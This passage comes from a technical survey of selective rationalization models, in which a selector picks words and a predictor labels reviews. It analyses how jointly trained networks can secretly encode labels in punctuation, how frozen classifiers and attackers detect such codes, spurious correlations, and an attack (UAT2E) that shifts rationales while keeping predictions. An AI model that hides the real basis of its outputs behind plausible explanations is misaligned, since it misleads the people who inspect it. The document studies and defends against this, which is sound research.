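The definition also covers rationales that look reasonable. Suppose "thick foam" appears in 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones, and the negative ones also contain complaints. The selector picks "thick foam" in the positive reviews and a complaint in the negative ones. A review containing the phrase has a 0.60 probability of being positive, but knowing that the selector picked the phrase raises this to 1. A reader would attribute all of that certainty to the foam, although much of it comes from the absence of complaints, which the rationale doesn't show. Any selector that weighs praise against criticism before choosing probably does this to some extent.

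### How a code gets started

A code can arise during training without anyone designing it, even if the selector starts out as a poor classifier. In their work on aligning rationales with inputs, Liu and colleagues show a negative review of a beer's aroma that complains of stale cereal grains. The selected rationale is a single hyphen, yet the predicted label is correct.

They explain such cases with a feedback loop. Suppose the first, more or less random selections happen to include a hyphen in 55% of negative reviews and 45% of positive ones. A predictor that treats the hyphen as a sign of a negative review is then right 55% of the time. The selector can then lower the loss by picking hyphens more often in negative reviews and less often in positive ones, which makes the hyphen a better sign and leads the predictor to rely on it more. This process, called degeneration, is how joint training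 can arrive at the comma code without anyone intending it.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that the selection can give away the answer even in a clean dataset. A pattern that is independent of the label in the dataset can still depend on it among the words that a particular selector picks. This differs from a correlation already in the data, such as the link between a beer's taste and its looks that Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*

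One experiment illustrates the risk. A selector was trained only on the penalties for length and switches, so it picked a random 10% of each review about aroma. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment.

The 95% did not carry over to validation data, which limits what the experiment shows. This selector never received any information about the labels, so the predictor probably had no real code to learn and memorised chance patterns in the training set instead. The danger comes from joint training, where the selector gets feedback from a predictor like this one and can turn a chance pattern into a rule that also works on new texts.

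### Interlocking

A selector can also get stuck without encoding the answer in its selection. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Suppose the task is to predict the rating for palate, but the selector starts by picking sentences about appearance. The predictor adapts to those sentences and learns nothing about words like "creamy" or "watery". If the selector then switches to a sentence about palate, the predictor does poorly on it and the loss rises. Training therefore pushes the selector back to appearance, and neither module can improve alone.

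Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the predictor a bad start. Before joint training, it learned for 10, 15 or 20 passes from the first sentence of each review alone, which is usually about appearance. Their remedy is A2R, which adds a second predictor. This one receives a softly weighted version of the text, so it can learn from words that the selector would have left out, and a penalty pulls the two predictors' outputs together. Liu and colleagues later ran the same test on DAR, which uses a frozen classifier. The table shows F1 against human annotations:

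| Passes on first sentences | Aroma: Lei and colleagues' model / A2R / DAR | Palate: Lei and colleagues' model / A2R / DAR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.5 / 69.2 / 73.9 | 5.5 / 45.5 / 60.0 |
| 15 | 49.3 / 51.7 / 74.2 | 1.3 / 27.7 / 60.1 |
| 20 | 11.0 / 46.3 / 74.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 59.8 |

A2R helps when the start is moderately bad but fails completely on palate after 20 passes. The comparison with DAR is a little uneven because DAR selects individual words, while the results for the other two models come from Yu, Zhang and colleagues, whose models select whole sentences.

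Lei and colleagues' model predicted the palate rating correctly 75.6% of the time, even though its rationales contained almost nothing that people had marked as relevant (an F1 of 0.6 out of 100). The accuracy could come from a leftover correlation between ratings for different aspects or from a code that developed during joint training, and these figures can't distinguish the two.

Liu and colleagues also trained the selector in advance to reveal the label by including the first word of a review if the label was positive and leaving it out if it was negative. They then started normal joint training on palate. When the selector initially followed this rule for 63.1% of reviews, Lei and colleagues' model still reached a rationale F1 of 43.9. When it initially followed the rule for 75.5%, F1 fell to 8.8, yet final accuracy was 87.6%. From the same 75.5%, DAR reached a final accuracy of only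 78.6% but an F1 of 49.7, so a developer who compared the two models by accuracy would choose the one with much worse rationales.

### Evidence from trained models

A planted code shows that joint training can preserve encoding, but not how often encoding arises. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that when a selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of features. To detect this, the paper proposed EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input. Because these subsets are chosen independently of the label, EVAL-X has to learn what the features themselves indicate, so it should output about 0.50 when given only a comma.

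According to Holvoet's summary, *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly that the design alone does not make these models interpretable, because people can't interpret how they select rationales. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper also presents evidence that some remedies for degeneration are not guaranteed to prevent it.

In her own experiments, Holvoet used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model receives a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. Classifiers needed the claim to do this well. With equal numbers of the two labels, a classifier that received both the claim and the document reached a validation accuracy of 0.93, while one that received only the document reached 0.53.

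She then trained Paranjape and colleagues' model, with BERT as both selector and predictor, and added a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. If the prediction depended on what the selected words mean, this should have reduced accuracy to near chance. The table shows the run with the highest validation accuracy in each setting. The last column gives the accuracy of the ordinary full-text classifier when it receives the same rationales:

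| Model | Share of claim selected | Accuracy | Full-text classifier on the rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 10% of text | 90% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| No penalty, 20% of text | 93% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Penalty on claim, 10% of text | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Penalty on claim, 20% of text | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Holvoet defines the degree of unfaithfulness as the difference between the last two columns, which is 0.33 for both models with the penalty. Some of that difference may not reflect unfaithfulness, because the full-text classifier was never trained on fragments.

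The comparison with the document-only classifier is more convincing. Every word in a selection is also in the document, yet the whole document gave an accuracy of only 0.53. The rise to 0.82 must therefore come from which words the selector picked, unless the document-only classifier missed a lot of evidence.

One of these rationales was for the claim that Papua "comprised all of Indonesian New Guinea and it was cultured". It consisted almost entirely of the words "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", with "papua" repeated many times, and the model correctly predicted that the document supported the claim. The model without the penalty selected nearly the whole claim and got the label wrong.

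The penalty forces the model into unusual behaviour, but similar behaviour appeared without it. Across 14 ordinary runs, the rationale included between 2% and 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting weights. Some runs that selected only 2% to 4% of the claim still reached a validation accuracy of 0.85 or 0.86, close to the best runs in the table. The average degree of unfaithfulness was 0.21 when the rationale was 10% of the text and 0.11 when it was 20%. So the low values for the ordinary models in the table partly reflect which runs the table includes.

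Holvoet could not work out what the codes were. The words showed no clear pattern, and estimating each word's contribution to the prediction took too much computation to give useful results. She suspects the information is in the pattern of selected positions. Encoding may therefore be hard to detect by reading rationales.

The results on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, are weaker. With no part of the question or answer selected, the models reached a test accuracy of 0.60 or 0.64, compared with 0.74 for a classifier that read everything. But the MultiRC results don't include a document-only classifier for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the passages.

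Automatic scores can also miss encoding. If a score trains a new classifier on the rationales, as FRESH does, that classifier can learn the code too. EVAL-X avoids this, but Puli and colleagues prove that it does not always rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. For example, a selector that always picks the first two words doesn't encode, but its rationales usually contain little evidence, so a selector that picks strong evidence and encodes a little would score higher. Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, which adds a penalty for the extra information that the selection provides.

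### Testing rationales on a frozen classifier

DAR's remedy is to have a second classifier read the rationale. It first learns from full texts, and its weights then stay fixed. With $q$ for the ordinary predictor and $q_t$ for the frozen classifier, the loss for a rationale $z$ with label $y$ is

$$-\log q(y\mid z)-\log q_t(y\mid z)+\text{penalties on length and switches}$$

The second term trains only the selector. If the selector picks a comma for a positive review, the ordinary predictor may have learned that a comma means "positive" and give the label a probability of 0.99. The frozen classifier has not learned this code, and a comma carries almost no information about the review, so it should give the label a probability near 0.50, which adds 0.69 to the loss. Selecting "a gorgeous deep amber colour" instead would reduce this term sharply.

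Liu and colleagues motivate the design by testing a trained model's predictor on full texts. On hotel reviews about cleanliness, the predictor in Lei and colleagues' model did well on the model's own rationales but labelled every full review negative. On reviews about service, it recognised only 1% of the positive full reviews. A predictor that had learned to detect praise should have found some in the full text.

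On beer reviews, with rationales about as long as human ones, DAR reached an F1 of 79.8 for appearance, 74.4 for aroma and 66.6 for palate. The best competing scores were 72.9, 70.0 and 58.0. The difference was much larger with BERT. On appearance, DAR's F1 was 72.8 and that of Lei and colleagues' older model was 20.5, even though the older model had higher accuracy (92.1% against 89.9%).

The paper also states a theorem that DAR's ordinary predictor will give the same output for the full text as for the rationale if training reaches the optimum. The proof shows only that the frozen classifier treats the two alike and that the ordinary predictor is right on rationales. It doesn't restrict the ordinary predictor's output on full texts, which that predictor never receives in training, so it doesn't establish the theorem. DAR's predictor did work well on full texts in most of the experiments,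 so the claim may often hold in practice.

A more serious gap is that DAR's frozen classifier tests the rationale and not the prediction. The selector could pick "a gorgeous deep amber colour" together with a comma that signals the label to the predictor. The phrase would pass the frozen classifier's test, while the ordinary predictor could still base its label on the comma. The selector could also choose "thick foam" because the review contains no complaints. The frozen classifier would accept the phrase as evidence for a positive label and could not detect why it was selected.

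Holvoet instead adds a loss equal to the squared difference between the outputs of a frozen classifier and the ordinary predictor when both read the same rationale. If the selector and predictor used a comma as a code for the answer, the predictor would still have to reach nearly the same output as a classifier that ignored the comma, so the code would be much less useful.

This reduced the average degree of unfaithfulness from 0.21 to 0.08 for the shorter rationales and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the longer ones. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the loss rewards agreement with the same kind of classifier that is used to measure unfaithfulness. The share of the claim in the rationale also now stayed between 60% and 98%, which is a better sign because the loss does not include the claim.

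### Codes in pretrained language models

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard design chooses worse rationales when small recurrent networks are replaced with BERT or similar models, even though these models represent language better. On beer aroma, replacing a one-layer recurrent network with BERT lowered the F1 of Lei and colleagues' model from 41.8 to 32.0.

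They also counted how often BERT made a correct prediction from a nearly useless rationale. Their criterion required the rationale to include at most 20% of the words that annotators had marked, and to consist at least half of punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. It applied to 12.4% of test reviews. When they required only 30% of the rationale to be words of this kind, the figure rose to 47.7%, but that threshold is rather generous because ordinary English prose contains many such words. (Yuan and colleagues call this "failure" and reserve "degeneration" for rationales about the wrong aspect.)

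Their explanation is that BERT's later layers make the vectors for different words too similar. In each layer, every word's vector absorbs information from the other words, and in the final layer the vectors vary far less than in earlier ones. The selector then has trouble telling "caramel" from "the". This could explain why its first selections are poor, and a powerful predictor could then learn to infer the label from them.

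PLMR, the remedy Yuan and colleagues propose, splits one pretrained model in two. The first seven of BERT's twelve layers select the rationale, removing irrelevant words in two stages, and the remaining five predict the label. On a set of short reviews, PLMR reached F1 scores of 56.8 for appearance, 64.0 for aroma and 50.2 for palate, compared with 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1 for the best earlier BERT-based method.

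PLMR also trains the predictor on full texts and adds a term $\lambda h(L_r-L_x)$, where $L_r$ is the label loss on the rationale, $L_x$ is the label loss on the full text, and $h$ is an increasing function. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, and one of the two functions they suggest is $h(x)=x$. With that choice, the label losses add up to

$$L_r+L_x+(L_r-L_x)=2L_r$$

The full-text loss cancels, so the predictor would learn nothing from full texts. The other suggestion, an exponential function, avoids this. Removing the full-text losses lowered F1 by only 1.8 to 4.5 points, so most of PLMR's improvement seems to come from how it selects words.

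The split may also weaken the guarantee that the predictor receives only the rationale. In the printed loss, the predictor's input is masked text, but BERT's later layers normally take vectors from the earlier layers. By the seventh layer, the vector for a comma can contain information about the whole review. If PLMR passes these vectors on, masking the other words doesn't remove that information, and the predictor could infer the sentiment from a comma without any agreed code. Yuan and colleagues' scores measure agreement with annotators, so they can't rule this out.

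### Attacking the predictor

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues propose A2I, a method that looks for codes by trying to exploit them. It adds an attacker, a second selector trained to pick words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a comma as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a comma from a negative review to make the predictor label that review positive. The attacker will usually fail if the predictor relies on "gorgeous", because few negative reviews contain the word.

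Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker learns to fool the current predictor. In the second, the selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to give each class an equal probability when it receives the attacker's words.

The attacker had a very high success rate against Lei and colleagues' model on all three aspects of the beer reviews. With A2I's extra training, the rate fell to around 50%. This is evidence that the ordinary predictor relied on patterns that also occur in texts with the opposite label. It is weaker evidence that the patterns were meaningless, because a negative review can contain genuine praise that an attacker could pick.

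The paper considers such mixed reviews and shows that the predictor should still give real evidence a probability of at least 0.75, provided it is at least as common in texts with the matching label as in others. The reasoning also shows how the method affects a code. Suppose the selector picks a comma from every positive review and the attacker picks one from every negative review. Half of the commas that the predictor receives come with a target of 1 and half with a target of 0.5, so its best output is

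$$\frac{1+0.5}{2}=0.75$$

The comma code would therefore survive with perfect accuracy but less confidence, and its label loss would be 0.29. Suppose "gorgeous" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, and both selectors pick it whenever they can. The best output is then $(0.20+0.01)/0.22$, or 0.95, which gives a loss of 0.05. So A2I gives genuine evidence a lower loss than the code without ruling the code out, much as the counterfactual selector does in CAR. However, the attacker would have succeeded nearly every time against a surviving comma code, so the observed rate of 50% suggests that such codes rarely survived.

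Adding A2I to Lei and colleagues' model raised F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points across all nine beer settings. All the text experiments used a single random seed. Repeated runs would have been useful, since Holvoet's models selected from 2% to 94% of the claim depending on the seed.

### Whether InfoCal's guider would prevent a code

InfoCal's guider learns the real connection between words and labels from the full text, but it doesn't offer the same protection as DAR's frozen classifier because it never receives the rationale as input. The discriminator only checks whether the predictor's feature vectors resemble the guider's, and a predictor that has learned a code can produce the right vectors from punctuation.

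In the earlier example, the guider's vector is 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones. If the selector picks a comma from each positive review and a full stop from each negative one, the predictor can turn the comma into 2 and the full stop into −2. The vectors then match perfectly, and the label loss is as low as the guider's. The shared output layer makes no difference, because it receives the same vectors from both models.

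InfoCal's other penalties are smaller for the code than for a fluent phrase. With the weights for beer reviews, the bottleneck and language-model terms together add about 0.005 to the loss for selecting one comma with a probability of 0.9, and about 0.014 for selecting a fluent five-word phrase.

The guider could still make codes harder to learn. If its vectors also distinguish praise for a beer's colour from praise for its foam, a code with two symbols can't reproduce that variety, and the discriminator could detect the difference. The selector would then need a richer code, such as the first comma for colour and the second for foam. Such a code is still possible, so the guider offers weaker protection than having a separate classifier read the rationale.

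Liu and colleagues also object more generally that bad selections may distort any helper module trained from scratch beside the selector and predictor. This objection applies only to a limited extent to the guider, since the rationale can affect it only through the shared output layer. They also compared DAR with Huang and colleagues' method, which is closer to InfoCal than DAR is because it trains a full-text model alongside the rationale model. Its F1 scores on the three beer aspects were 70.7, 59.3 and 52.0, well below DAR's. But the two methods differ in more than whether the full-text model is frozen, and F1 doesn't measure encoding.

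None of these experiments tested InfoCal. Sha and colleagues' results make the crudest codes unlikely on the beer reviews, because about 90% or more of the selected words were in passages that annotators had marked. However, a selected comma counts as correct if it is in a marked passage, and precision stays high if a sensible phrase also carries a code. The version of InfoCal without the guider also agreed reasonably well with annotators, so we can't credit the guider with preventing meaningless selections. Sha and colleagues also chose which trained models to report by how well the selected words matched the annotations, which probably would have excluded any run that had degenerated.

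Holvoet's comparison would be easy to run on InfoCal by giving its rationales to a separate classifier, preferably one trained on random fragments, and measuring how much accuracy is lost. Liu and colleagues' planted code would be a harder test. InfoCal would start with a selector that marks positive reviews by including their first word. If it recovered more often with the guider than without it, that would be the first direct evidence that calibration protects against encoding.

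## Rationales that rest on spurious correlations

A selector can choose the wrong words even without a code, because the training data may link a label to words that have nothing to do with it. In beer reviews, people who like how a beer smells usually like how it tastes, so praise for the taste predicts a high rating for smell. This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not reflect what determines the label. It is in the data from the start, unlike the correlations that selection creates.

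*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer, with a positive label for smell. The reviewer describes the smell as earthy, with grass and lemon peel, then finds the palate similar, with citrus and oak, and calls the beer "nice and crisp" overall. All three sentences help predict a high rating for smell, but only the first is about smell.

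### Faithful to the model and wrong about the label

Suppose a beer has a high rating for smell, but the selector picks the sentence about the palate, and the predictor outputs "positive" because that sentence is favourable. The rationale is faithful to the predictor, which received only that sentence and relied on its ordinary meaning. But it gives the wrong reason for the smell rating. Chang and colleagues likewise note that such a rationale may faithfully report the model's behaviour without explaining how inputs and labels are related.

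Which of these matters depends on the user. A developer checking the classifier needs to know that it relies on the palate, because it will fail on beers that taste good but smell bad. A brewer who wants to know what drinkers thought of the smell needs the sentence about smell. If a new training method makes the selector choose that sentence, it has produced a different classifier, whose predictor now receives words about smell, rather than corrected the explanation of the old one.

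### When taste predicts the smell rating better

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, describe the correlation with a small probability model in which half of the beers come from a reputable brand. The comment on smell is favourable with probability 0.9 for these beers and 0.1 for the others, and the same probabilities apply separately to the comment on taste. The smell label then matches the smell comment with probability 0.9.

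If the taste comment is favourable, the smell comment is also favourable with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. The smell label is therefore positive with probability $0.82\times0.9+0.18\times0.1=0.756$, even though taste does not influence that label.

In this model, the maximum mutual information criterion still ranks the smell comment first. But the model assumes that the classifier understands every comment, and a phrase like "barnyard funk" is hard to recognise as praise. If the classifier misreads one smell comment in five and no taste comments, the ranking changes:

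| What the predictor receives | Probability of the right label | Mutual information with the label (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Smell comment, always read correctly | 0.900 | 0.368 |
| Taste comment | 0.756 | 0.138 |
| Smell comment, misread one time in five | 0.740 | 0.120 |
| Colour of the bottle | 0.500 | 0 |

The taste comment is now the most informative rationale available to the classifier. A tight length limit could have the same effect if "tastes great" fits within it and a full description of the smell does not.

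Even when the smell comment ranks first, the selector may not learn to choose it. A selector that starts by choosing the colour of the bottle can lower its loss by switching to either the smell comment or the taste comment, and if it switches to taste, interlocking can keep it there.

The label may also influence the text, as when a reviewer sums up a beer in line with the scores. Chang and colleagues construct an example where the smell comment determines the label with probability 0.9, and the overall comment matches the label with probability 0.9. The palate comment agrees with the other two when they agree and is a coin toss when they don't. Each of the three then predicts the label with probability 0.9, so the criterion does not favour smell. If the overall comment matched the label with probability 0.95 instead, the criterion would rank it first, the palate comment second at 0.925,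 and the smell comment last.

### Invariance across environments

To break the tie, Chang and colleagues use additional information about where each text came from. They divide the data into environments, such as brands of beer. Some brands are better at smell and others at palate, so the mix of comments varies, but the connection between the smell comment and the smell label should stay the same. Their method, INVRAT, looks for a rationale $Z$ that satisfies

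$$\max_Z I(Y;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Y\perp E\mid Z$$

where $E$ is the environment. The constraint means that knowing the environment must not help to predict the label from the rationale.

In their tied example, suppose a second environment has favourable smell comments 60% of the time instead of 50%, and nothing else changes. The table shows the probability of a positive label after a favourable comment and of a negative label after an unfavourable one:

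| Comment | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.900 / 0.900 |
| Overall | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.926 / 0.867 |
| Palate | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.912 / 0.883 |

Only the smell comment meets the constraint. To enforce it, INVRAT trains one predictor on the rationale alone, with loss $L_i$, and another on the rationale and the environment, with loss $L_e$. The selector minimises $L_i+\lambda h(L_i-L_e)$, where $h$ is an increasing function, so the penalty is larger when the environment improves the prediction. For the overall comment in the table, the improvement is only about 0.001 nats if the environments are equally common. That is enough to break a tie between the two comments, but if the overall comment were a noticeably better predictor, $\lambda$ would have to be very large for the selector to choose the smell comment.

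Chang and colleagues first tested INVRAT on film reviews with a comma or full stop inserted at the start of each sentence. The choice of mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% in the test data. Lei and colleagues' model selected the inserted marks in 78% of test reviews and was 72% accurate, while INVRAT never selected them and was 87% accurate. Chang and colleagues left out the three-player game because it was bound to fail, since any mark the selector left behind would help the complement predictor.

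They then trained on beer reviews with strongly correlated ratings. With rationales of 20 words, F1 against human annotations was as follows:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' model | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| Three-player game | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| INVRAT | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

On appearance, the three-player game had slightly higher validation accuracy than INVRAT (82.6% against 81.3%) despite its much worse rationales.

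These results depend on information that a developer may not have. To create the beer environments, Chang and colleagues predicted the target rating from the ratings of other aspects, which must therefore be available, and grouped reviews by the size of the error. Because this grouping also uses the target rating, the link between smell comments and smell ratings may differ between groups, although the theory requires it to be the same. They also chose their models on validation data with weaker correlations, which a developer with only biased data could not do. In the film experiment, the inserted marks carried no information in the validation data.

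In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu and colleagues object more broadly that splitting data into useful environments requires knowing in advance which correlations to break. They cite theoretical work arguing that a split can almost never expose every spurious feature. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same invariance constraint to toxic language detection, where a developer would likewise have to find environments in which the biases vary.

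### Minimum conditional dependence

MCD, the method in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, needs no environments. In Liu and colleagues' probability model, the taste comment gives no further information about the smell label once the smell comment is known. In causal graph terms, the smell comment d-separates the taste comment from the smell label, meaning that it blocks every path between them. The selector should therefore choose words such that, once they are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label.

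One predictor reads both the full text $X$ and the rationale $Z$, and learns to predict the label from each. The selector then minimises the divergence between its two outputs, plus the usual penalties on length and switches:

$$D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid Z)\big)$$

Liu and colleagues prove that the rationale d-separates the label from the rest of the text exactly when it includes all the label's direct causes in the text. They assume that the label has no effect on the text, which rules out Chang and colleagues' example. In that example, the overall comment still carries information about the label once the smell comment is known, so MCD would favor selecting both.

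Another difficulty is that the training objective measures statistical dependence, not paths in a causal graph. If taste and smell comments always agreed, selecting the taste comment alone would reduce the divergence to zero, even though that comment doesn't cause the label.

The objective is also closer to the maximum mutual information criterion than the paper suggests. If the predictor estimates both distributions perfectly, the average divergence is

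$$H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X)=I(Y;X)-I(Y;Z)$$

The selector cannot change $I(Y;X)$, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising $I(Y;Z)$. In the probability model, the divergence is 0 for the smell comment and 0.231 for the taste comment, and their mutual information with the label differs by the same 0.231 nats. The two criteria rank all rationales identically, so MCD would also rank the taste comment higher if the classifier often misread comments about smell.

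Any advantage must then come from how MCD is trained. Its predictor learns from full texts, so it can learn what smell words mean even when the selector does not pick them. The experiments fit this explanation, because MCD also does well when spurious correlations are not the main problem. On a subset of the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had filtered to weaken the correlations, MCD with BERT reached an F1 of 87.1 for appearance, compared with 14.7 for their model.

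On the unfiltered reviews, MCD's rationales also matched the annotations more closely than INVRAT's did. In one review, the writer could smell only "a malty cherry whiff" in a smoky bar. MCD selected only words about the aroma, while Lei and colleagues' model selected only words about the palate.

### Treating spurious features as noise

In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features can still compete with real causes under MCD. They also argue that a penalty added to the usual criterion, as in INVRAT, is hard to get right. In the probability model, the taste comment has 0.138 nats more mutual information with the label than the colour of the bottle, which is irrelevant. Taste therefore scores higher than the colour until the penalty on taste reaches 0.138 nats. Above that, a selector that has chosen taste words could improve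 its score by switching to words about the bottle.

Their alternative, MRD (maximising the remaining discrepancy), judges a rationale by what happens when it is removed. With $X_{-Z}$ as the remaining text, the selector maximises

$$D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_{-Z})\big)$$

Removing the taste comment leaves the smell comment in place, so the prediction should not change. Removing the colour of the bottle has no effect either. In the probability model, both removals score exactly 0, whereas removing the smell comment scores 0.231. A selector that picks irrelevant words therefore would not improve its score by switching to the taste comment.

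The table shows F1 on the unfiltered beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected. It gives two sets of results for Lei and colleagues' model because the MCD and MRD papers disagree:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' model, in the MCD paper | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, in the MRD paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
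| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

MRD has the highest F1 on every aspect, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Lei and colleagues' model scores 60.0 for appearance in the later paper and 23.6 in the earlier one. MCD beats the higher figure by only 3.9 points and MRD by 5.7. The INVRAT scores in both papers come from another publication, so a fresh run might improve those too. The aroma results for Lei and colleagues' model had a standard deviation of 21.7 across five runs, which suggests some runs selected the right words and others failed badly.

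MRD's argument requires the smell comment to contain everything in the text that bears on the smell rating. Liu and colleagues justify this by saying that annotators label each aspect by reading the comments on it. But on BeerAdvocate, the drinker writes the review and gives the rating. The smell comment is an imperfect record of the experience behind the rating, and a favourable taste comment can supply some of what it leaves out.

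This has the same effect as misreading one smell comment in five. Removing the taste comment then changes the prediction by 0.078 nats on average, compared with only 0.060 for the smell comment. MRD would therefore select the taste comment over the smell comment instead of treating it as noise. It would probably also select the inserted punctuation in Chang and colleagues' film reviews, because the punctuation depended directly on the label and so carried information that the review did not.

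Repeated evidence causes a different problem for MRD, as it does for comprehensiveness. If a reviewer praises the smell twice in equivalent words but the length limit allows only one of the passages to be selected, MRD treats real evidence as noise.

The method also loses the main attraction of the selector-predictor design, which is that predictions come from the rationale alone. Its predictor trains on full texts and on the text left after the rationale is removed, but never on rationales. A developer who wanted predictions from rationales would have to train another predictor afterwards, as FRESH does. The main results report agreement with annotators but not accuracy.

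### Selecting what the network uses

The 2025 method in *Breaking Free from MMI*, called N2R (norm to rationale), drops the label from the selector's objective altogether. The predictor still learns to predict the label from the rationale, but the selector minimises

$$-\log\lVert \text{Enc}(Z)\rVert_2$$

together with the penalties on length and switches. $\text{Enc}(Z)$ is the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the rationale, and the double bars denote its length, or norm.

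Liu and colleagues base this on earlier findings that the weight matrices of trained networks respond strongly to inputs in a limited set of directions. For example, a layer that doubles the first entry of its input and multiplies the second by zero turns (3, 0) into (6, 0), with a norm of 6, and (0, 3) into (0, 0), with a norm of 0. If training has aligned useful words with the directions that the network preserves, a large norm indicates that the network is using the rationale.

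This addresses the tendency of ordinary training to stop after finding enough evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with rising shares of true rationale words, the norm kept growing, and grew faster, after the label loss had levelled off. With about 15% of the words selected, F1 was:

| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' model | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
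| N2R | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| N2R with the label loss added | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The combination works best, perhaps because the label loss helps the selector find some evidence early on and the norm then encourages it to find the rest.

However, the objective doesn't distinguish causes from spurious correlations. If the predictor has learned to use taste words, they should produce a large norm, and the selector will keep choosing them. The predictor trains only on the selector's choices, so N2R depends on those choices being reasonably good from the start. The beer experiments probably don't test this, because their training sets are the same size as those of the filtered subset in the MCD paper.

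A large norm also does not prove that the words affected the prediction, because it measures the whole feature vector, including directions that the output layer may ignore. N2R is therefore a promising way to find additional evidence, but it does not solve the problem of misleading data.

### Shortcuts that come from the guider

InfoCal's guider does not keep the selector from relying on taste words, even though it takes the full text as input. The guider learns from the same reviews and labels, so taste words help it predict the labels too, and its information bottleneck cannot filter them out.

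In the case where the networks misread one smell comment in five, the best predictions from both comments differ from those based on smell alone. The table gives the probability of a positive smell label:

| Smell comment, as the networks read it | Taste comment | Guider, using both | Predictor, using smell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 0.47 | 0.74 |
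| Unfavourable | Favourable | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 0.14 | 0.26 |

When the smell and taste comments disagree, the guider's prediction slightly favours the taste comment. The guider and predictor share an output layer, so different probabilities require different feature vectors. A predictor that receives only the smell comment can produce just two vectors, while the guider produces four, ignoring its random noise. The discriminator can detect this difference, and the generator loss then pushes the selector to add the taste comment. The label loss already rewards adding it, so calibration reinforces the shortcut.

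Pretraining and freezing the guider, as DAR does with its classifier, would not remove the shortcut if the training data stayed the same. Liu and colleagues also consider helper modules with access to the full text to be of limited use against correlations in the data. Training the guider on reviews where taste and smell ratings often diverge could help, because taste would then be a weaker predictor of smell. But a developer would need to know which correlation to look for and then find such reviews.

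InfoCal's good results on beer reviews provide little evidence about whether its rationales rest on spurious correlations. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier work generally trained on subsets of the reviews in which aspects were less correlated. Sha and colleagues' training sets, a small fraction of the collection's 1.5 million reviews, probably came from such a subset.

To test directly whether the guider passes its shortcut to the selector, a researcher could train two versions of InfoCal on the film reviews with inserted punctuation. The selector would read the inserted marks in both versions, but the guider would read them in only one. If the selector chose the marks more often in that version, the guider would be passing on its shortcut.

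## Rationales that change when the prediction does not

A selector can choose relevant words in one text and irrelevant words in an almost identical one. Suppose a classifier labels a beer review positive and highlights "a gorgeous deep amber colour" as its rationale. If someone adds a few meaningless words to the review, the label may stay positive while the highlight changes to "into a pint glass". A rationale is stable to the degree that it stays the same when the text changes in a way that should not matter.

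Stability is different from both accuracy and faithfulness. The classifier in this example is right both times, even though its rationale changes. A selector that always picked the first two words would be stable when someone added a sentence at the end, whatever the prediction depended on. A rationale can also change and still be faithful, if the predictor received different words.

### Changing the rationale and keeping the label

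Zhang, Kong and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), tested stability with an attack called UAT2E. "Adversarial" here means that an outsider alters the text, not that networks compete during training. UAT2E searches for short strings of words that, when added to the texts in a dataset, change the selection as much as possible while changing the prediction as little as possible. The search requires access to the model's weights. One version of the attack steers the selector away from the words it originally chose, and the other steers it towards the added words.

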